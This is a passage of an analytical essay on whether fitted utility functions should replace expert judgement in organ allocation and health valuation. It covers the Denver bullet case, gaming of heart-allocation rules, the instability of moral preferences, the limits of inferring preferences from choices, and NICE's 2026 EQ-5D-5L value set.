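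An institution can also reduce inconsistency without a formula. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, their errors partly cancelled out and the correlation rose to 0.35, higher than the typical model's. A model fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. The drawback of averaging is that every expert has to read every case.

### A trade-off has no outcome to check

S is the only term in the equation that can be calculated without knowing the diagnosis. Without the diagnoses, nobody could have told whether a psychologist's departures from the weights were lapses or insights.

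Goldberg proposed the method for situations in which outcomes are unknown, and assumed that a result from a task with known outcomes would still hold. One of his examples was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who must judge from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The assumption is reasonable there, because each caller either does or does not attempt suicide, even if the centre never finds out. But no later event will show whether ten more points of survival were worth sending a heart 300 extra miles. A model of a surgeon's trade-offs may well be more consistent than the surgeon, but to call it more accurate, someone would first have to say what the right trade-off is. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies without outcome data, so the averages they report can't show whether such a model is more accurate.

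The finding that random weights do little harm doesn't carry over either. Different weights give similar predictions when the attributes tend to go together, as good grades and good test scores often do. Dawes gives the example of two scores, one counting attribute X twice as much as Y and the other doing the reverse. If X and Y are unrelated, the two scores have a correlation of 0.80, but Dawes warns that agreement is not assured when attributes are negatively related. By the same arithmetic, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.50 if X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, and to zero at −0.8. With scarce organs, the patients most likely to die waiting may also be those who would survive least well after a transplant. If the correlation between urgency and expected survival reached −0.8, two committees that weighted them two to one in opposite directions would produce unrelated rankings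 of the same patients.

### The argument from authority

The case for replacing expert judgement on trade-offs therefore has to rest on something other than accuracy. One argument appeals to the limits of what experts are entitled to decide:

1. Experts have authority on the facts of their field.
2. Their training gives them no special authority on trade-offs between people.
3. A utility function makes those trade-offs explicit and applies them consistently.
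4. So institutions should set the trade-offs openly and have a function apply them.

A dispute about police bullets in Denver shows why the argument is attractive. In 1974 the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, split the question. Policymakers said they cared about stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight them, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely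 to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

*Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* concludes more generally that failing to separate facts from values wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes. But Denver was an easy case, because the winning bullet was better than the old one on every criterion and nobody had to accept a loss. When two patients need the same heart, one must lose out, and equal weights are as open to dispute as any others.

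Experts have authority on facts, but it is narrower than the argument suggests. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes recounts, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the recorded features did. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. On this evidence, institutions should rely on experts to choose and measure attributes, and be more sceptical of their overall verdicts.

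Facts and values are also harder to separate than the argument assumes. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, questions the common view that science deals only in facts, and that values enter when people apply those facts. The lung score's move from one-year to five-year survival after transplant gives a reason to doubt that view. Forecasts over either period are factual, but the choice of period favours some patients over others. An expert who makes that choice as a technical matter has already made part of the trade-off.

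**Authority on trade-offs.** The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In its favour, a survival curve doesn't show how to weigh a patient who may die next week against one who would live longer with the organ. Hospital professionals and the general public disagreed about this in the lung exercise, and no medical finding could show which group was right.

A doctor might reply that experience with patients is a kind of moral knowledge. Someone who has watched people wait on a ventilator and treated others through years of complications after a transplant knows what the two sides of the trade-off are like, while a member of the public who spends eight minutes on a website may not. This is a good reply, but much of what the doctor has learned is factual knowledge about how patients live, which the doctor can pass on to whoever sets the weights. Patients know this first-hand, and healthy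 professionals can get it wrong. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German physicians about software that would predict the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves. One respondent, worried about biased software, warned that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life. A healthy doctor could misjudge disabled patients' lives in the same way.

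Doctors also learn false lessons from experience. Meehl argues in *Credentialed Persons, Credentialed Knowledge* that clinical experience consists of anecdotes and so inevitably mixes truths, half-truths and falsehoods, which only scientific methods can tell apart. Researchers can test a claim about a treatment in a trial, but they can't test a claim that urgency matters more than later survival, so neither surgeons nor anyone else can earn authority on such trade-offs by being proved right. Meehl's point therefore puts doctors' moral views on a level with other people's, not below them. Doctors' experience is a strong reason to consult them, but it does little to justify letting them settle the trade-offs alone.

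A fitted function makes trade-offs explicit and applies them consistently, but they can be consistently wrong. If the experts whose decisions it was fitted to share a prejudice, its weights will contain that prejudice. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) develops a theoretical model in which an algorithm can correct the biases in human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Inconsistent decision-makers sometimes accept people they would usually reject, and the results reveal the mistake. If the decisions are too uniform, the algorithm preserves the bias or makes it worse. Because the correction depends on outcomes, it could reveal that an employer underestimates some applicants, but not that a hospital gives too little weight to distance.

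Published weights are easier to criticize than a surgeon's hunch. But when an analyst infers the weights from past decisions, they may not describe anyone's reasons. Psychologists call a model fitted this way "paramorphic", meaning that it imitates the judgements without following the thought process behind them. People can learn from the published weights how the function will rank them, but less about what the experts had in mind.

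Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. An elected board could set the trade-offs and leave doctors to apply them under written guidance, or a panel could decide each case by averaging its members' ratings. A function can treat like cases alike with little effort, provided its attributes cover everything that makes them alike. Many doctors doubt that they would. When Benzinger and colleagues asked about risks, 146 respondents mentioned dehumanization, and some of them complained of decisions that ignore the individual. Another 88 respondents mentioned greater objectivity or less bias as a benefit. The survey was about predicting one patient's wishes, not ranking several patients, but the worry about ignoring the individual applies to both and is the main argument for leaving experts some discretion.

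### Discretion as a safety valve

Discretion lets someone depart from the ranking when the function has missed something important, but each exception disadvantages somebody else. Dawes points out that if an admissions committee accepts a student with a low score because of some special talent, it must reject a student with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. This is a reason to search for exceptions among all the candidates, but doing so takes much of the time the formula was meant to save.

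People also notice a formula's errors more readily than their own. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better. An obvious error is a good reason to correct that case, but it doesn't justify going back to a method that makes more errors overall.

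Out-of-sequence allocation, which procurement organizations defend as a way to avoid wasting organs, is discretion of this kind. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, report that such allocations rose from 2 per cent of kidneys in 2020 to 18 per cent in 2023. The number of discarded organs also rose, so they doubt that all of these allocations were necessary. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a larger supply of hard-to-place organs could have raised both numbers. Their stronger evidence is that the rate across all organs fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 9 per cent by early 2026, after federal officials began to scrutinize the practice in 2025. Such a fast drop suggests that many of the earlier exceptions were avoidable.

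Anagnostides and colleagues would replace this discretion with fixed triggers, such as a limit on how long an organ has gone without a blood supply. That would prevent favouritism, but it would limit exceptions to the emergencies that the rule's designers foresaw.

### The heart pump and the 2018 rules

Doctors can also influence a ranking without departing from it, because they control some of its inputs. Since 2018, the rules for adult heart transplants in the United States have sorted patients into six levels of urgency. These rules are not a learned utility function, but they take into account the device that supports the patient's heart, which any score might use. A patient with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart move blood, goes into the second-highest level, while a patient with a durable left ventricular assist device, a pump meant for long-term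 use, goes into the fourth, a lower priority than under the previous rules.

After the change, the share of patients who had a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7.0 per cent to 24.9 per cent. Anagnostides and colleagues cite these figures, from a 2020 study by Huckaby and others, as evidence that doctors chose the pump partly to move patients up the list, which they call "the device game". The pump carries risks, including bleeding and poor blood flow to the abdominal organs, so some patients may have faced extra danger for a higher place on the list. Any patient who moves up this way also pushes back others whose doctors did not do the same.

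Doctors may have had legitimate medical reasons to use balloon pumps more often, a possibility Anagnostides and colleagues mention only briefly. The new rules changed what was best for each patient. If a balloon pump now leads to a transplant within weeks and a durable device means a long wait, a conscientious doctor may choose the pump without meaning to exaggerate the patient's condition. Some of the rise may not reflect a change in treatment. When the rules send hearts to balloon pump patients sooner, those patients will make up a larger share of transplant recipients even if doctors use the pumps as they did before.

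A threefold rise fits either reading, but data on how ill the patients were just before they received the pumps would help distinguish the two. If the new pump patients had healthier blood pressure and heart function than those who received pumps before 2018, gaming would be the more likely explanation. If they were just as ill, the rules may have led doctors to choose a reasonable treatment. The two readings call for different remedies, because penalties would deter exaggeration but would punish doctors who were doing their best for a patient under the rules.

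Doctors must already support device use with physiological measurements, but Anagnostides and colleagues think this leaves too much room for gaming. They recommend that scores rely less on attributes doctors can alter, and that officials audit device use at random and penalize cases without a clinical justification. A continuous score would also make gaming less tempting, because a small change in treatment would no longer move a patient up a whole level, although doctors could still alter the score's inputs. Stricter audits would need a board to decide whether each pump was justified, and its members would have to use the same kind of clinical judgement as the doctors they were checking.

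## How well a fitted function represents what people prefer

A hospital's records show that a patient received a balloon pump, but not why the doctor chose it. Survey answers don't show the reason for a choice either. Suppose a researcher asks a woman which of two patients should get a kidney, and she picks the one who has waited seven years over the one who would gain five more years of life. She may simply prefer that result, or she may have weighed the reasons on both sides and reached a considered judgement that she would stand by. She may also have answered from habit, because she always serves whoever has waited longest, or she may have read the wrong column.

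The data look the same in all four cases, so an analyst would fit the same weights. But a hospital has good reason to follow a considered judgement and none to follow a slip. Asking the woman again would expose many slips, but a habit could produce the same answer every time. It therefore makes sense to check whether a function encodes anyone's preferences before asking whose it should encode.

### Testing the heart survey

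In a heart transplant survey by Zilberstein and colleagues, a computer program questioned each of the 26 respondents until it had narrowed that person's six weights to within a set tolerance, which took between 17 and 74 questions. Another 22 people gave up, after eight questions on average, and the researchers left them out of the results. Some may have been bored, but others may have found the trade-offs impossible to make, so the results may overstate how readily people make them.

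Each respondent then answered ten more questions, which the researchers chose at random and did not use for fitting. The fitted functions predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers correctly. They could hardly ever predict an exact tie, and without the 12 answers of "too close to call" they got 80.0 per cent right. Coin tosses would get about half of those right, so the functions had clearly captured some of what the respondents preferred.

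Most of the errors were on choices between systems that the functions scored similarly. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the rejected system scored no more than 0.1 above the chosen one, accuracy rises to 93.6 per cent, which Zilberstein and colleagues describe as nearly perfect. But that margin is generous. Life years gained per donor ranged from 5 to 22, so at the average weight, 0.1 is equivalent to 4.6 extra years of life per heart.

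The average weights can be converted into rates of exchange using the same ranges. The last column of the table shows these rates, calculated for this report from the rounded weights.

| Goal | Range | Average weight | Standard deviation | Change worth one life year per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 4 points |
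| Patients transplanted within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
| Miles a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 540 miles |

The weights for biologically disadvantaged patients, who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies, have a standard deviation larger than their average. Since no weight can fall below zero, a few respondents must have given this goal a large weight while most gave it a small one. Members of the public would probably disagree with each other even more than these respondents, who all came from academic communities.

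A weighted sum may be too simple for the way people think, so the researchers also tried language models. Half the respondents had explained at least one answer in writing. The researchers gave three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and Mistral 7B) these people's earlier choices and explanations, and had them predict the ten check answers. The best result was 73.1 per cent correct, or 79.2 per cent when the models were also given the fitted weights. The weighted sum got 82.3 per cent for the same people. The remaining gap is only four answers out of 130, and at least two of the models are small, so a stronger one might well close it. The comparison supports the weighted sum as a predictor, but it doesn't show that people decide by adding up points.

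### What a score of 0.95 means

In the simulation, the policy trained on the averaged weights achieved 0.95 of the score of a policy with perfect foresight, while the existing rules achieved 0.66. Both scores were calculated with the elicited function. If all 26 people had answered by tossing coins, the researchers could still have averaged the resulting weights, trained a policy on them and compared it with perfect foresight, and the policy might well have reached 0.95 again. The figure therefore shows only that the training worked, so it isn't evidence that the function is right. The lower score of the existing rules is unsurprising, because nobody designed them to maximize this function.

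Both ratios also depend on an arbitrary zero, here the worst level of every goal. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would leave all the preferences unchanged, but the ratio for the existing rules would fall from 0.66 to 0.41 and the ratio for the new policy from 0.95 to 0.91. A safer measure is the share of the gap between the existing rules and perfect foresight that the new policy closes, which is 84 per cent wherever the zero is set.

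Most of this improvement did not depend on the survey. Zilberstein and colleagues also simulated a simple policy that uses no survey answers. It gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years and ignores the other five goals. It scored 0.430 against the new policy's 0.441, achieving 92 per cent of the new policy's improvement over the existing rules. The survey made more difference to socio-economically disadvantaged patients, 66.2 per cent of whom received a heart under the new policy, compared with 60.8 per cent under the simple one.

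The simulation also relies on statistical forecasts of how long patients would have lived with hearts they never received. If those forecasts overestimate survival for some patients, a policy that favors patients with high forecasts will look better than it is, and better answers from respondents would not correct that error.

### Asking about outcomes or about patients

Zilberstein and colleagues asked about whole allocation systems because they think questions about individual patients confuse means with ends. To answer such questions well, a respondent has to guess how a rule will work out across thousands of patients. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible might pick the sicker patient in every pair, without realizing that very sick patients may live only a short time after the operation. Answers about results also remain useful when donor supply or the standard of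 treatment changes, because the best rule may then change even if people's goals stay the same.

This argument is strong where the respondent cares only about results, but people may also care about how each person is treated. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Some gave lower priority to patients who had committed serious crimes or drunk heavily, because of what those patients had done rather than any effect on the results. Others thought that counting a patient's dependents at all was unfair to people without children. Two allocation systems could have identical totals on all six heart goals even if one passed over patients for being childless. The elicited function would score them equally, even though many people would not.

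Outcome questions could include another goal, such as keeping down the number of patients who lose their place to someone who has waited less. This would work for respondents who would trade fairness against other goals, but not for those who treat fairness as a limit and think no gain in life years could justify turning someone away for being childless. Weights cannot express such a limit, but designers can impose one before they optimize. The heart simulation already rules out donors with an incompatible blood type and journeys of more than 1,000 nautical miles. Outcome questions are therefore the better way to learn trade-offs, but an institution also needs to ask which reasons for choosing between patients are acceptable.

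Some of the listed goals are partly means to other goals on the list. Long journeys can damage a heart, so a respondent who penalized distance for that reason counted life years twice, much as the flat hunter counted location three times.

### Answers that change when the question is repeated

A function can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are fairly settled. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are by asking people the same questions repeatedly. In two online studies, participants chose between two imaginary kidney patients at a time, with 60 pairs in each session and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study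 and 52 in the second, all of whom had given at least 300 answers.

People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on average for easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 10 to 14 per cent of the time on the four pairs that divided participants. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent, but its tables support the lower range.) Two sittings would conflict more often than these rates suggest, because someone who departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

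*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the patients differed in more conflicting ways. Participants in both projects were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, so doctors or real patients might answer more consistently.

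Carelessness doesn't explain most of these changes. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, which on one pair averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for usual ones. The best predictor of a change was how close the two patients were in the person's own fitted score. A person who finds two patients equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her mind. On this reading, the forced choice makes stable preferences look unstable. The heart survey's "too close to call" button was a sensible response to this problem.

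A further test is harder to explain as indifference alone. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each, which leaves more room for error. An imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88.6 per cent agreement. People probably do shift between sessions, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

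Instability matters most for surveys that choose each question based on earlier answers, as the heart survey did. The questions that narrow the weights fastest are those on which the respondent is nearly indifferent, and their answers are the least stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well this approach works depends on assumptions about people's moral preferences and on how much their answers vary. When Zilberstein and colleagues added large random errors to simulated answers, their method's error in the weights stayed below 0.35, against a target of 0.05. The method handled the added errors better than a rival method, but an error near 0.35 could change which goals come first.

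The right remedy depends on why people's answers change. If the changes are noise, the analyst should average over them. If people are learning what they think, their later answers should count for more, because an average would mix a view they have abandoned with one they now hold. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that the most consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Based on their choices, these participants could have either worked out what mattered to them or got tired and looked only at the top few lines. For the least consistent participants, individually fitted models made errors about 16 percentage points more often than for the most consistent, and in three of four tests the models became less accurate over time.

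### Reasoning that a weighted sum leaves out

The kidney interviews give some idea of why people chose as they did. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues told the 20 participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for kidney allocation. Participants discussed which patient features should count and then talked through three choices between patients. Two of these choices came from the pairs on which people had often changed their answers in the earlier experiments. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

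Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight can't express. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A weighted sum that counts dependents adds as much for the second child as for the first, so it would rank a patient with two children above an otherwise identical patient with one. The analyst could fix this by recording only whether a patient has any dependents, but that would misrepresent someone who thinks the number matters.

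Other participants let one attribute determine how much another mattered. Two counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Rules like these violate the condition Debreu identified for adding scores, and recoding one attribute at a time won't make an additive function fit them. An analyst can add terms for combinations of attributes, but estimating each new term requires more answers.

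Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. One first said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should not matter, but then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks more like someone arriving at a considered judgement than like inconsistency, but it would have been counted as inconsistency in a survey that recorded only the choices.

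Even so, many interview participants said that assigning weights and adding them up was the closest description of what they were trying to do, though they could rank the features only roughly and could not supply numbers. Weighted sums also make preferences easier to learn. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the only assumption about people's preferences is that more of each good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Assuming a weighted sum makes the task manageable but loses some accuracy. The loss may be smaller for totals across a whole transplant system than for individual patients, whose circumstances prompted many of the exceptions in the interviews.

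### Different values behind the same choices

A deeper problem is that people with different preferences can give the same answers, even if those answers are perfectly stable and the people really do add up points. Suppose Maria would send a heart up to 60 extra miles for each percentage point of survival. Tom cares more about survival and would accept 90 miles, but he misjudges distance, and 100 miles on the screen seems like 150 to him. He therefore rejects anything over 60 actual miles per point. Maria and Tom answer every question about survival and distance the same way, so an analyst would give them the same weights.

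The fitted weights represent Maria's preferences but not Tom's. Both would refuse to have a heart travel 700 extra miles for ten more points of survival, but Tom would accept if he had an accurate sense of the distance. The analyst could never distinguish the two by asking more questions of the same kind. The analyst could test Tom's sense of distance, but would still have to judge whether the extra 50 per cent is a mistake. Tom might reply that long journeys really do seem worse to him than the mileage suggests, in which case it is part of what he values.

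Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and the procedure that turns those wants into actions, neither of which can be observed directly. Given a suitable procedure, any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it, and the second description is hardly more complicated than the first. In a still simpler description, the person wants nothing and just acts this way. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any description most people would find reasonable is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to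 include human biases in detail.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work finds similar problems in the reward functions AI researchers commonly use. It adds that using more flexible utility functions makes the situation worse. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, the natural explanation is that they like apples. But a utility function that gives 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits just as well, and it is useless for predicting what the shopper will buy next.

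Analysts can dismiss the absurd explanations. People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree in their inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, and that an analyst has to supply such assumptions too. Most preference surveys assume that people understand the question, answer sincerely and make errors at random. These assumptions are reasonable, but Tom's errors are not random, and an analyst could not discover that from any amount of choice data.

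Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a richer assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An analyst who adopts it would expect particular kinds of mistakes and would trust decisions more when people had thought about them longer. But in the kidney experiments, slower answers about the same pair of patients were more often the unusual ones, so extra time may be a sign of doubt rather than better judgement.

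### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise a wider objection, which would apply even if analysts could identify preferences perfectly. People usually have reasons for preferring one option to another, based on values such as fairness, honesty or health. On this view, people construct preferences from their values when they need to choose, so a function fitted to the preferences leaves out the reasons and values that produced them.

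A fitted function does not record why people hold their preferences, and this matters when circumstances change. Two respondents might give the same weight to transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, one to make up for the obstacles these patients face in getting onto the waiting list and the other to help people who have had hard lives. If a new programme removed those obstacles, only the first would want to lower the weight. Their fitted functions would be identical and would not capture this difference.

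A utility function also requires that people can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better, and yet not think them equally good. Improving one option slightly can reveal the difference. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, but many people would still be undecided. The heart survey's "too close to call" button did not distinguish between options people found equally good and options they could not compare, and the fitting method treated both as near-ties in utility.

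Institutions have to choose even when respondents cannot compare the outcomes. A donor heart, for example, lasts only a few hours outside the body, and somebody must get it. The need for a decision justifies having some rule for hard cases, but it doesn't create a preference where none existed. The number used to choose between the outcomes then comes from the analyst's method or the institution's policy, and the institution should not present it as what people wanted.

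Another reply is that a utility function can include values as attributes. The heart survey included goals that represented fairness, and respondents could weight them as they liked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps but think it too crude, because values rarely correspond to anything so easy to measure. In the heart survey, a patient counted as socio-economically disadvantaged if their community scored at least 80 on an index of distress. A poor patient in a prosperous district did not count, although few people would leave such a patient out of their idea of fairness.

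The best reply comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves, who concede that they think learning a reward function is suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. They mainly criticize using preferences to guide general-purpose AI systems, and allocating hearts is a much narrower task. The people who finished the heart survey seemed willing to make trade-offs, since they called only 12 of the 260 check questions too close to decide. The main reason for doubt is that 22 others gave up, and nobody knows how many of them did so because they objected to the trade-offs.

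Defenders of fitted functions could also let people discuss their reasons and revise their answers before anyone fits the weights. This would bring the function closer to people's considered judgements, but it costs far more than an online survey and gives whoever leads the discussion some influence over the result. It would also require a different test of success, because a function can predict a person's choices and still rank new cases for reasons the person would reject. Researchers would have to show people the function's rankings in unfamiliar cases, explain what produced them and ask whether they agree. The ten check questions in the heart survey tested only whether the function could predict the next answer.

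## Whose preferences should count

Whoever commissions a utility function has to decide whose answers go into it. At least five groups have some claim: the people the decisions affect, the general public, the professionals, the institution that pays for or runs the system, and whoever happens to answer. A function could predict every answer that the 26 people in the heart survey gave and still be the wrong one for a transplant network to use, because no patient, donor or taxpayer had chosen those 26 as representatives.

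Patients can claim that their preferences should count because they know what an illness is like, taxpayers because they pay for treatment, and institutions because they have to keep the service running. Health economists have argued about these claims for decades, because health services use people's preferences to help decide which treatments to buy.

### How Britain puts a number on health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in worse health as a fraction of one.

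The fraction is calculated from a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, that patients fill in about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five possible answers for each topic, which makes 3,125 combinations. A mathematical model called a value set then converts each combination into a utility, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). A value set is therefore a learned utility function with five attributes.

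Patients describe their health, but the weights given to those descriptions come from the public. NICE's manuals call for preferences from a representative sample of the UK population. The newest value set, reported by Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, is based on 1,200 interviews about 102 health states. Each participant valued ten of these states, according to a plain-language summary with the same title from ISPOR, a health economics society.

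The interviews used the time trade-off method. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks the participant to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and changes its length until the two lives seem equally good to the participant. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years in the described state, that state has a utility of 0.7. If the state seems worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. A participant who finds this 20-year life only as good as four healthy years values the state at −0.6, because they would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid it.

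Rowen and colleagues excluded answers that participants said they would reconsider, which should have removed some mistakes. They then used a statistical model to estimate values for the states that nobody had valued. The worst possible state had a value of −0.567.

### Why patients give higher values

Patients usually rate their own health higher than the public rates the same state from a description. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call this a near-universal finding. One explanation is that the public doesn't know what living in that state is like. Healthy people who imagine losing the use of their legs, for example, tend to think about the shock of the change and forget what would stay the same.

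Another explanation is that patients adapt. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collects the arguments on both sides from 82 articles, several of which distinguish kinds of adaptation. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair sport and really enjoy it. A survey of healthy people would miss this gain. But a patient may also expect less of life, deny how bad things are or forget what full health was like. Some writers compare such a patient to a happy slave, who has come to prefer slavery but would still be better off free.

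The comparison is a fair warning against taking every contented answer at face value. It is much less convincing as a general reason to ignore patients, because someone would have to show that a particular group's contentment comes from lowered expectations rather than new skills. The old British value set left little room for successful adaptation. Bray, Edwards and Schneider (2024) point out in *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* that anyone who reported the worst level of mobility could score at most 0.34, however good their equipment and however well the rest of their life was going.

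*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates two choices that the debate often treats as one, whom to ask and what to ask them to value. Patients and members of the public can each value their own health or a written description. What they are asked to value may matter more than who is asked. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states overall, though patients gave lower values than the public with the time trade-off method. Patients gave higher values when they rated their own health.

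Bray and colleagues asked 504 members of the public and 368 people with impaired mobility to weight seven aspects of life with a mobility problem. The public rated most of the described states as worse, but the statistically significant differences on single items were only about 0.01 to 0.02. Both groups ranked pain first and being able to get around second, but people with impaired mobility ranked being able to contribute third and the public ranked it fifth. An agency that surveyed patients but showed them the usual written descriptions might therefore change its results less than either side expects.

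People sometimes object that patients will exaggerate their suffering to get more treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients usually give higher values than the public, which makes treatments that improve their health look less worthwhile. This is true of cures but not of life-saving treatments. Suppose the public values life with paralysis at 0.5 and paralysed people value it at 0.8. A cure adds 0.5 QALYs a year using the public's value, but only 0.2 using the patients' value. Saving a paralysed person's life without curing the paralysis adds 0.5 using the public's value and 0.8 using the patients'. So neither set of values always favours patients, and a patient who wanted to manipulate the result would need to know which treatment was under review.

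### The case for asking the public

The usual argument for using the public's preferences is that taxpayers fund the health service and should have a say in how it spends their money. A related argument is that public health care is a form of insurance, which people buy before they know which illness they will get, so the preferences that matter are those they hold while still healthy. The Washington Panel, an American expert group that set standards for this field in 1996, also appealed to a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose without knowing their own future health and so cannot favour themselves.

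Helgesson and colleagues answer that the taxpayer argument concerns who should influence policy, not who values a health state most accurately. They tentatively conclude that patients give the most accurate values because they are better informed. The distinction is useful, and Sweden's agency for drug subsidies in effect acts on it by preferring values from people who are living in the health state. According to *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, the agency reasons that these people know the condition best and that values should reflect adaptation to it.

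In NICE's system, a utility records how bad a health state is for the person in it, and also sets a rate of exchange between better health and longer life. When NICE compares a migraine drug with a cancer drug, it applies that rate across different people. Patients with migraine know best what it is like, but that experience gives them no special authority on how much extra life for someone else is worth giving up to relieve it.

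The public might not have answered that question either. Participants in the British interviews considered only their own health. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organization OHE, contrasts this with studies of how people think the health service should share out its resources. Many participants in those studies would rather improve dying patients' quality of life than extend their lives, whereas the new value set tends to favour extending life. Both results can be accurate, because a person might give up little of her own life to avoid pain and still think that a health service should relieve pain first.

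*Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* (Powell, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) reports on six focus groups with 30 British adults. Participants were surprised to learn that the values came from people imagining illnesses, and many wanted patients' answers to have priority. One compared the practice to asking people who don't own a Porsche what it is like to drive. Another suggested giving half the weight to the public and a quarter each to patients and carers.

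This is awkward for anyone who defends using the public's values on democratic grounds, because the same grounds would give the public a say in the choice of method. But thirty people are too few to speak for the public, and the researchers had just shown them data in which the public, compared with patients, overestimated the effects of physical problems and underestimated those of mental ones. A group that had first heard the taxpayer argument might have answered differently.

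### The switch to new weights in 2026

NICE confirmed on August 27, 2026, that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. The old weights came from interviews in the early 1990s. NICE had declined to use an earlier set for England, published in 2018, after independent reviewers raised concerns about its data and modelling.

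Before the switch, researchers recalculated 39 past decisions on medicines. The table gives their results from NICE's consultation document.

| Type of medicine | Share of NICE's medicine appraisals | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Over half | −12% |
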